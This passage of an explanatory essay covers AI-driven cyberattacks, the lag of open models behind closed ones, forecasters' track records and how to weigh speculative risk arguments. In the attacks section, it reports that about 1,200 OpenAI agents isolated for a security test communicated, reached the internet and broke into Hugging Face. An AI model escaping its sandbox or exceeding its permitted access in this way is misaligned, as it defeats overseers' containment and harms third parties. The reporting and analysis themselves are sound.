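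The most urgent case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing at the start of September 2026. If open models stay 4 to 7 months behind, they will match it between January and April 2027. A firm that first heard of the danger from the Zero Energy results in December would then have one to four months left. The NCSC says only that open models will probably reach this level "during 2027". AISI warns that its measurement doesn't show whether open models will repeat the recent jumps, so they could also fall further behind. By contrast, browser makers could start replacing encryption years before anyone had built a quantum computer able to break it.

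These months also protect people only from attackers who rely on open models. A government with its own AI developers, or a criminal who gets around a closed model's safeguards, doesn't have to wait.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

AI agents have already been used in real attacks. Chan and colleagues report that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a security test found a way to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

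Criminals have used AI more deliberately. In November the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free tool that connects to AI models and automates break-ins. A programmer released it in July, supposedly to help companies test their own defences, and attackers were using it by August. Its victims are in banking, government, energy, health care and other sectors. Some attackers gained high-level access less than three hours after choosing a target. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 copies of its control panel exposed on the internet, according to JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which carries the text of the alert. The programmer took the original down in October, but other people's copies still circulate.

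The damage the FBI describes is serious, but of a familiar kind. In South Korea, attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. In 2017, attackers without AI agents took data on about 147 million people from the American credit agency Equifax. Reports can also exaggerate an attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* says another attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers of a backup service, while the FBI mentions only attempted sign-ins.

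AI has also been used to attack governments. Engadget reports that an AI-powered attack took down some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions for days. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that separate AI-assisted attacks hit the Canadian government and the European Commission. "AI-assisted" can mean anything from an agent that carried out the whole attack to a criminal who used a chatbot to edit an email, so we can't tell from these cases how much the AI contributed.

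It is also unclear how many attackers use open models. In September *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, said that most documented criminal use had so far involved closed models. But much of that documentation comes from the companies that run closed models, and these companies can't see what people do with downloaded models. When the FBI looked at ARTEX consoles that attackers controlled, it found mostly Chinese models, especially cheap ones from DeepSeek. That may reflect a change since the summer, or just a better view of what attackers were already doing.

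On 1 December the FBI announced a 90-day campaign through all 55 of its field offices to help firms protect themselves (Constantin, 2026, *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices*). The campaign started about four months after the first ARTEX attacks, which is quick for a government but slower than ARTEX's users, who had needed only weeks.

### When a small lead might become decisive

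So far, the advantage has shifted between attackers and defenders without giving anyone lasting control. Some writers think much faster AI progress could change that. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state whose AI learned to improve itself could gain an advantage no rival could challenge. They expect rivals to sabotage such a project before then, and compare the result to nuclear deterrence. Chan and colleagues also think an intelligence explosion could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, and that rivals might strike first to prevent it.

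A lead can grow in this way even if the rival stays the same number of months behind. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a leader six months ahead has AI that can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as its rival's. If the doubling time fell to one month, the tasks would be 64 times as long. This is the best argument for taking a small lead seriously, but it depends on an acceleration that nobody has yet demonstrated, as the last two sections showed.

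The leader would also have to turn its better AI into power. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of what strategists hoped for. He thinks the main limit has been a shortage of human experts, which AI will relieve. AI does seem likely to let a state mount more attacks at once. But more attacks may not give it control, because a country under attack can disconnect its most important systems, repair the flaws and retaliate by other means.

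The United States had the atomic bomb to itself for four years without gaining a decisive lead. AISI found a gap of only months between closed and open AI, but it measured that gap from public releases. A company or government that kept its best model secret could be further ahead than outsiders knew, and rivals would find it hard to deter or sabotage a project they couldn't see.

RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes between a temporary gain from being first and an advantage that reinforces itself. A security company whose AI finds more flaws than its rivals' this year may still lose customers when somebody releases a better one. Its lead may last if the AI also helps it build its next model sooner. METR's results at Anthropic suggest that AI has begun to speed up model development, but not that rivals can no longer catch up.

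### How quickly people adopt AI

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use those products. The last stage depends on how fast organisations can change. Electric motors, for example, did little for factory owners until they redesigned their factories, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to adopt AI most cautiously where mistakes are dangerous. They think the best protections against misuse are outside the AI model, such as email filters and well-maintained software.

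The spread of ARTEX fits this view poorly. Attackers began using it within about a month, because a criminal needs no budget approval, staff training or safety review, and usually loses little if an attempt fails. Defenders have to test repairs and replace old machines while keeping services such as hospitals running. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how slowly organisations change, that may be bad for computer security, because it slows defenders more than attackers.

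Their claims about the scale of the effects are better supported. The attacks of late 2026 stole data and interrupted services, but none of those described here shifted power between states. The companies adopting AI fastest are also mostly unusual. Anthropic now leaves most of its coding to Claude, but few hospitals have an AI company's staff or its reasons to adopt AI quickly.

Defenders can use the same AI. CNAS, an American security think tank, judged in September 2025 that AI had on balance helped them by letting them do more work and respond to attacks as they happened, but warned that this might not last. Defenders also know their own networks and can search them openly. If an attacker can buy a successful run for $168, the owner might find the same weakness first for a similar sum, though somebody would still have to fix it.

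Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the Zero Energy result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or get past a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, given the security practices his agency commonly sees. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also admitted none of his advice was new. Many organisations have evidently gone years without following it.

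RAND's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, published in July 2026, suggests that the ability to recover from such failures could become a decisive advantage, letting countries and firms that prepare well for repeated AI accidents and attacks overtake those that won the race to build the technology. Its evidence is four imagined scenarios, which show only that this could happen. But the argument gives governments a reason to spend money on hospital computers even if they care mainly about beating their rivals.

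## How well forecasters have foreseen technological change

People have made thousands of definite predictions about technology that, unlike imagined scenarios, can be marked right or wrong, and many are old enough to check. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for lessons in predictions that reached at least ten years ahead. He worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how far to trust its own long-range forecasts. His main finding was that very little can be learned from the old predictions.

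### Forecasts that nobody can mark

Many forecasts were too vague to judge. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't specify how often a reliable forecast has to be right. Another from the same year was that there would be a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which that came true depends on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

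Other forecasts were precise enough to check. One from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, which was only about 3 per cent too high. But population grows fairly steadily, so simply extending the past trend might have worked as well. Muehlhauser rarely found forecasts compared with a simple method like this, and without such a comparison it is hard to tell a skilful forecast from an easy one.

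Most of the old forecasters also gave no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration.

*The Year 2000*, a famous 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, has most of these problems. It lists 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright published eight experts' verdicts on the list, and Muehlhauser (2017) reports that the experts judged about 45 per cent of the forecasts accurate. The forecasts of widespread computer use in business and cheap worldwide communication were among the best, while those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst.

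How bad a result 45 per cent is depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that for each item one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely, and that they would probably agree with "about 90-95 per cent" of these estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected more than nine in ten of the items to come true. He also points to the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" possibilities, on which they would have bet at even money "give or take a factor of five". The top of that range, five to one in favour, is a probability of 83 per cent, so they must have thought the items on the main list more likely than that. If he is right, they were very overconfident. But nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same 100 items, so we don't know whether 45 per cent was a poor result for the time.

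### The Brier score

The Brier score is the usual measure of how accurate probability forecasts are. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

Suppose someone gives an 80 per cent chance that one company will launch its new rocket this year and a 30 per cent chance that its rival will. The first company launches and the second doesn't. The two errors are 0.2 and 0.3, their squares are 0.04 and 0.09, and the score is the average of the squares, 0.065. A person who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

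Forecasters who exaggerate can expect a worse score under this rule. A forecaster who correctly believes that something has a 70 per cent chance can expect a score of 0.21 if she says so, and 0.30 if she says 100 per cent.

Muehlhauser's reading allows a rough Brier score, where lower is better, for Kahn and Wiener's forecasts. If they had given every item a 90 per cent chance and 45 of the 100 came true, they would have scored 0.45. Somebody who knew nothing about technology and gave every item a 50 per cent chance would have scored 0.25. Kahn and Wiener still anticipated many developments, so their main fault was overconfidence.

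A Brier score doesn't adjust for how hard the questions are, though. A forecaster who sticks to easy questions can get a better score than one who tries hard ones, so forecasters can be compared fairly only if they answered the same questions.

### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock designed his studies to avoid most of these problems. From the 1980s he asked 284 experts on politics and economics to assign probabilities to a fixed set of answers to each question. One question was whether a country's defence spending, as a share of its budget, would rise, fall or stay about the same over ten years. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, a baseline that most older exercises lack. On average the experts did only slightly better than random guessing, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends.

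Muehlhauser found that Tetlock's work is weaker evidence than people often suggest for the claim that expert predictions are no better than chance five years out. Accuracy fell towards chance, but less than he had assumed, and most of the "long-term" forecasts Tetlock had scored by 2005 reached only three to five years ahead. Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, which made superforecasters famous, mostly asked about the next one to six months.

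In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published results for forecasts of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. So expertise can improve forecasts decades ahead on some subjects. But few of Tetlock's questions concerned new inventions, and it isn't clear whether predicting those is more like predicting the spread of nuclear weapons or changes in borders.

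### Two reviews of the futurists

The most useful records of technology forecasts come from two 2022 reviews that reached nearly opposite conclusions. For one of them, *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they had thought about the future but were not famous for having been right about it. A small firm, Arb Research, searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions and graded them. The table covers the predictions for at least 30 years ahead.

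| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving out ambiguous | Right, counting ambiguous as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky used the first of the two percentages. He was impressed by Asimov, who predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on their phone screens. But Asimov also expected cars that float a foot or two above the ground. Heinlein did badly, especially on the hard predictions, where he got 1 right and 16 wrong.

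The other review, by a software engineer, assessed futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones. Among those who had made enough clear predictions to score, the best got 10 per cent right. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3 per cent right. Ray Kurzweil, who had expected molecular assembly to be used to fight poverty by the 2020s, got 4 out of 59 right, or 7 per cent.

The reviews disagree partly because they cover different people. Only Kurzweil appears in both, and his results differ because the reviews count the ratings of his predictions differently. Volunteers had rated 105 of his predictions about 2019, made twenty years earlier. Karnofsky reports that 52 per cent of the ratings were "false" and that false or weakly false ratings outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one. This is already a poor record, and averaging the ratings for each prediction makes it look worse.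 About 12 per cent of the individual ratings were "true", but only 3 of the 105 predictions have an average rating of "true", because the volunteers often disagreed.

The engineer also counted near misses as misses and refused to score predictions that could hardly fail. Arb had marked as right a passage by Asimov in which computers "may well" help human creativity to the full, which nobody could ever have shown to be wrong. But Arb was not always generous. A reader of Karnofsky's article complained that Arb had marked as wrong Heinlein's 1949 claim that space travel would come much sooner than in fifty years, although Yuri Gagarin flew in space in 1961.

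The strict marks are the better guide for someone who has to act by a certain date, since a prediction that comes true twenty years late doesn't help them. Karnofsky, however, was answering critics who had called long-range thinking hopeless after he argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. He only had to show that thoughtful people sometimes get surprising things right decades ahead. Asimov's record does show that, though not that anyone can reliably predict when such things will happen. Most of the writers' predictions had no clear date, so Arb filled in the average for the same author.

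A hit rate also means little unless we know how difficult the predictions were. By the time of these reviews, the economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets, many of them against people who expected some dramatic change. That record is admirable, but a forecaster who always bets that things will stay much the same will miss sudden breaks such as the atomic bomb.

The engineer found that people with deep knowledge of a field did much better, such as a programmer who got about half of his predictions about computing right. But the engineer recalled these successes from memory, which tends to pick out people who were lucky. *Futurism's Track Record*, one author's impressions from reading many old predictions, suggests that futurists have been fairly good at predicting what would become possible, but too optimistic about when, and poor at predicting how it would affect society.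 If so, they are best at judging the first of the four claims about a sudden break, that a large jump in capability is possible, and worse at judging the claims about power and timing.

### Twenty years away

Forecasters have a reputation for always predicting that human-level AI is about twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested this on 95 predictions published since 1950. In 34 of them, human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed the same pattern. One explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the forecaster's work important, but too far off to be proved wrong during the forecaster's career.

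They also tested the joke that AI researchers predict human-level AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. The data did not support it, as only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their data had no column for whether a person was an expert. They had apparently used one recording whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Kurzweil and I. J. Good therefore appear as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, confirmed the error and pointed out that Grace could find it only because the data were public.

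Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them. The numbers in each group are small.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Of these groups, the people trying to build general AI were the most optimistic. This doesn't show who was right. They may have known more, or people who expect quick success may be more likely to choose that work.

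People who publish a date for the arrival of AI may be unusually optimistic. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which re-examines the same data, people who predict AI in public give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. When the British researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the 1970s, most correctly thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, but people remember the few who promised it within a generation.

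### AI since 2022

Better-designed tests have begun to produce results. Between June and October 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters took part in a tournament on long-term risks to humanity. Most of its questions will take decades to settle, but the first 38 had clear answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on those 38. Overall, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate.

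Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, language models scored much higher than either group expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the superforecasters were further off. Longterm Wiki (2026) reports that superforecasters had given the AI results that occurred an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. When an event happens, a single forecast of 9.7 per cent has a Brier score of 0.82 and one of 24.6 per cent has a score of 0.57, both much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50 per cent.

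Forecasters were most clearly wrong about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters' median date for an AI to reach the gold-medal standard was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, but AI systems reached it in July 2025.

The superforecasters had excellent records but failed seriously on the AI questions. Their errors were closer to one mistake than to several, because the questions all depended on the same underlying progress. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Superforecasters usually start from base rates, which works well on most questions but probably hurt them here because AI progress was about to speed up.

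In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) launched a panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, who answer new questions roughly every month. In 2026 the institute said that recent test results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. By then the experts knew how the tournament had turned out, but knowing about past errors was apparently not enough to correct their forecasts.

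People can also overestimate how fast AI will improve. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, describes month by month how AI takes over AI research and then surpasses human abilities. When the group graded the part about 2025, it found that progress on the things it could measure had been roughly two-thirds as fast as in the scenario. There, AI becomes a better programmer than any person in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At two-thirds of that speed, this would take about 34 months and happen in early 2028. The scenario described only one possible path, and some of its writers had expected things to take longer, so slower progress than it described doesn't prove that their forecasts were bad.

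By 2025 AI had advanced faster than most superforecasters expected in 2022, but more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted. The virologists who forecast the results of the laboratory trial with beginners expected much more from AI than it delivered. People may now tend to underestimate how well AI will score on written tests and overestimate how much difference those scores will make, but these few cases can't establish that.

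### The dates in 2026

Metaculus keeps a continuous record of its users' forecasts. At the start of the 2020s, they expected the first general AI system around the middle of the century. By early 2025, their median date was about 2031. It then moved later by about two years, and in July 2026 it was October 2032.

The crowd's forecast date shifted by nearly twenty years within about five years, which shows that the earlier date was a poor guide to planning. The shift is not a fault in itself, since a forecast should change when the evidence does. In 2025 the crowd moved its date later, which is mildly reassuring because a crowd that only ever moved its date earlier would probably be reacting too slowly to new evidence.

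The current dates are still far apart.

| Who answered | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | A "weakly general" AI passes a set of easier tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users | The first general AI system passes harder ones | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
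| The institute's expert panel | The same | 2050 |

The last two dates apply only if the event happens before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance. The panel's answers therefore imply roughly a 40 per cent chance (half of 80) by 2050. Without the condition, the median date would be later than 2050.

Different definitions explain part of the gap. On Metaculus, where many of the same people probably answer both questions, the forecast for the harder tests is about four years later than for the easier ones. The institute's definition is much more demanding still. It requires an AI to do better than nine out of ten professionals at law, accountancy, teaching and every other job that is mainly mental work, whereas a machine could pass the Metaculus tests and still be a poor accountant. The stricter definition could easily add another ten years.

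We can't tell how much of the remaining gap is real disagreement, because nobody has put the institute's question to the Metaculus crowd. The two groups also attract different people, and those who forecast AI on a website in their free time may be more impressed by it than the average economist. But the experts and superforecasters in the institute's surveys answered the same question, and their forecasts were only three years apart, which suggests that the wording matters a good deal.

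### Trends, dates and events without precedent

A measured trend is a good starting point for forecasts a year or two ahead. One reason, given by Armstrong and Sotala, is that people are fairly good at predicting progress that comes from steady work by many engineers, such as growth in the number of transistors on a chip. However, METR and the British AI Security Institute both had to shorten their estimates of the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can handle, so a sensible forecast allows for the trend to speed up as well as slow down.

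A forecast date twenty or thirty years off deserves much less trust. Even when graded generously, the three science-fiction writers' predictions were wrong more often than right. "October 2032" is best read as the middle of a range that starts before 2030 and runs past 2050. A government can use such a range by funding things that would be useful whether the change comes early or late, and putting off expensive measures that make sense only if it comes early.

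The timing of progress that depends on a new idea, as the atomic bomb did, is harder to predict. Armstrong and Sotala point out that mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem.

Forecasters' past results are very little help in judging their predictions of unprecedented events. Experts judge best when they face the same kind of task repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, and nobody can practise that way on intelligence explosions or mirror bacteria. In the tournament, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent, according to Longterm Wiki. We can't tell from the 38 settled questions which estimate is better. The superforecasters scored poorly on AI, which is a reason to trust their lower number a little less, but forecasters can badly misjudge how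 fast AI will learn mathematics and still be right that it won't cause extinction.

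## How much weight a speculative argument can bear

When forecasters' records are no guide, people have to rely on arguments that a danger does or doesn't exist, and those arguments can be wrong. If a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, that estimate holds only if the report's reasoning is sound. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how to allow for the possibility that it isn't.

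### The chance that the argument is wrong

Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound, and it is usually the only one of these numbers that a report gives. Suppose that it is one in a billion, that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The first term of the sum is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

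When the same formula is applied to an alarming argument, it gives a lower probability of catastrophe than the argument implies. Suppose an argument implies a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe but has only a 20 per cent chance of being sound, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent if it is unsound. The total is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8, or about 11 per cent. If the argument had only a 2 per cent chance of being sound, the total would be about 2 per cent.

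All these inputs are illustrative, though there is some evidence about how often arguments fail. Journals retract about one in 16,000 biomedical papers. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Even that rate would miss the many flawed papers that are never retracted. It is much harder to estimate how likely the disaster is if the argument fails. An engineer's mistake in proving that a bridge is safe doesn't mean the bridge will fall down.

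*Probing the Improbable* distinguishes errors of theory, model and calculation, because checking for one kind may not reveal another. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its actual age. Nobody then knew that radioactivity heats rock, so rechecking his arithmetic would not have revealed the error.

### Igniting the atmosphere

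In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller noticed that an atomic bomb might make the air hot enough for its nitrogen nuclei to fuse. That might release enough heat to fuse more nitrogen, spreading the reaction around the world. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, describes how Robert Oppenheimer took this to his superior, Arthur Compton, who recalled thinking that accepting Nazi rule would be better than risking the end of humanity. Further calculations soon convinced Teller and the others that the reaction could not happen.

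Teller and two colleagues wrote up the reasoning in 1946. Fusion adds energy to hot air, but hot air also loses energy as radiation, so the reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately assumed a very high rate. The loss was still larger than the gain at every temperature. The two were closest at around a hundred billion degrees, where the loss was 1.6 times the gain, and no bomb then planned could heat enough air to that temperature.

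The argument is persuasive because its conclusion holds even under assumptions chosen to make the danger look worse. The physicists still called further work "highly desirable", since they had so little experimental data. In 1979 two others confirmed the result and calculated that a runaway reaction in the sea would require twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as the oceans contain, as well as the explosion of a 20-million-megaton bomb in the water.

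Ord is more critical of how the scientists checked, in wartime, whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Secrecy ruled out outside review, and the scientists wanted the bomb to work. He also cites the Castle Bravo test of 1954, when a hydrogen bomb from the same laboratory exploded with three times the predicted force because its designers had wrongly treated one form of lithium as inert. Overlooking a whole reaction in this way could have mattered in the atmosphere calculation too. A threefold error alone would not have, because the safety margin was far wider than that at temperatures a bomb could reach.

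People often quote a probability for this danger. Nautilus cites a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, according to which Compton would go ahead only if the chance was below three in a million. *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) quotes a report that puts it at slightly less than one in three million, about nine times smaller. The 1946 calculation supports neither figure, because it compares energy gains with losses and gives no probability.

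According to the same report, the physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. He puts the chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity's existence at 90 per cent. That figure is P(X|A) in the formula, the probability if his model of the problem is right.

### Strangelets and black holes

In 1999 some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York, might destroy the Earth by making a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that might turn every atomic nucleus it touched into more of itself. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek had written that strangelets were a "speculative but quite respectable possibility". He added that a disaster was not plausible, but newspapers covered the story anyway.

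Wilczek then helped Jaffe, Busza and colleagues write the official review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. They argue that a disaster requires all four of these conditions. Large strangelets must be stable, medium-sized ones must last long enough to grow, they must have a negative charge, and the collider must be able to make them. The charge matters because a positive strangelet would repel nuclei and, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), would be harmless.

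The most persuasive evidence that colliders won't make dangerous strangelets was the Moon's survival. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for billions of years, many of them with more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should have been destroyed long ago. Physicists disagree about the properties of strangelets, but this argument depends very little on them.

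The argument from the Moon's survival needed repair. A strangelet made on the Moon might move too fast to react with anything, whereas one from a head-on collision in a machine could be almost at rest. Another team therefore considered cosmic rays that collide in open space, whose products would slow down and end up inside stars. If those products were dangerous, stars would explode more often than they do, so the team put the risk below two in a billion for each year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, over a million times the team's upper limit on the risk.

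Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found that the official reviewers had moderated their claims in a later version of their review, accepting that strangelets with particularly unfortunate properties could exist without violating any of the limits based on observation. This did not affect the theoretical case against such strangelets.

Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a subtler flaw in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. We could only find ourselves on a planet that had survived, even if most had been destroyed, so the Earth's survival doesn't show that destruction is rare. They used the Earth's age instead. If planets were often destroyed, most observers would live on ones that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. Their corrected limit on the risk was one in a trillion a year, lower than before, so the earlier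 argument's conclusion was right despite the flaw.

The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva raised a similar fear about tiny black holes. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered it with three arguments, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail:

1. Several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once.
2. If they didn't evaporate, they should keep their electric charge. Those made by cosmic rays would then have stopped inside the Earth, which is still here.
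3. If they lost their charge and could eat the Earth quickly, they would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can see are very old.

If each of the three arguments had an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong one time in a million. If the chance of disaster in that case were one in a thousand, the total risk would be one in a billion. But the arguments share some physics and the same authors, so they aren't fully independent.

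Ord and colleagues praised this approach but thought the safety report alone did not justify starting the machine. With 6.5 billion people alive, keeping expected deaths below 1,000 requires a probability of disaster below about one in 6.5 million. They doubted that anyone could show this without a good argument about what would happen if the report was wrong. That seems too strict, because even without the report physicists had no positive reason to expect a dangerous black hole. But they were right that a tiny number proves little by itself. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, a level at which nearly all the risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

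### Probabilities of an AI catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic. The first is to use records of similar cases, as insurers do, but no similar case exists for human extinction by AI. The second is to use a theory, as astronomers do when they combine physics with data on thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often a large one will come, but nobody has such a theory for AI. The third is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts spent months trying to persuade one another, and the middle half of their estimates for extinction by 2100 still ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent.

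titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, makes a similar point about data. A trend line through the deaths that AI has caused so far would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe today's AI and not the future systems that people worry about.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good forecasting record can't show who is right about very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion questions to tell them apart by Brier score. This argument is weaker than it seems, because it assumes that few of the questions are about rare events. If someone gave a 1 per cent chance to each of 500 unrelated disasters and none happened, that would already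 be strong evidence that she had exaggerated the risks, though it might not tell us much about her judgement of AI.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replies that stating beliefs as probabilities lets others track who is accurate. That works well for predictions about AI progress, but nobody would be alive to score a correct forecast of extinction. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives a better reply, that people who manage risks always have to work with rough probabilities because doing nothing is also a choice. The engineers who warned NASA before the *Challenger* space shuttle exploded in 1986 had no large trials to rely on either.

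Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, because a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification. That is a good principle, but they also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. One reader objected that the same uncertainty means they can't be confident of that either. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is fair against policies that depend on the risk being 3 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent, but weaker against policies that make sense at either figure.

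### Many uncertain steps

Splitting an argument into steps and multiplying their probabilities gives a result that is very sensitive to the inputs, as it was with the five premises about mirror bacteria, even though the method looks more careful than guessing.

Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps as if they were independent can make a danger look too small. In 1938 a sceptic could have listed six things that had to happen before anyone dropped an atomic bomb, given each an even chance, and arrived at less than 2 per cent. But some steps made others more likely. Once physicists had shown that a small bomb would work, a government at war was much more likely to pay for the factories. A list like this can also leave out other routes to the same result, such as the plutonium bomb.

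A chain of steps can also make a danger look larger than it is. Each added detail makes a story easier to imagine but can only make it less likely. People can also overlook a missing step when a story is vivid. Grey goo, for example, seemed more likely when people overlooked that manufacturers would have no reason to build a free-living replicator.

The choice of average matters too. Suppose a catastrophe needs four steps, and the true probability of each is equally likely to be 10 or 90 per cent. The average for each step is 50 per cent, so if the steps are unrelated, the chance of all four is about 6 per cent. If one unknown fact makes all four probabilities high or all four low, the chance is about 33 per cent. Someone who instead uses the geometric mean of 10 and 90 per cent for each step (the square root of their product, 30 per cent) gets less than 1 per cent for all four.

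In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 per cent and argues that ordinary averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. Commenters in *Dissolving AI Risk* disputed the essay's use of the geometric mean. Someone deciding how much to spend on protection should use the ordinary average, because it gives the overall chance of catastrophe. Bates has a point, though, that a few very dangerous possibilities can dominate that average, so it may not describe a typical case.

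### Pascal's mugging

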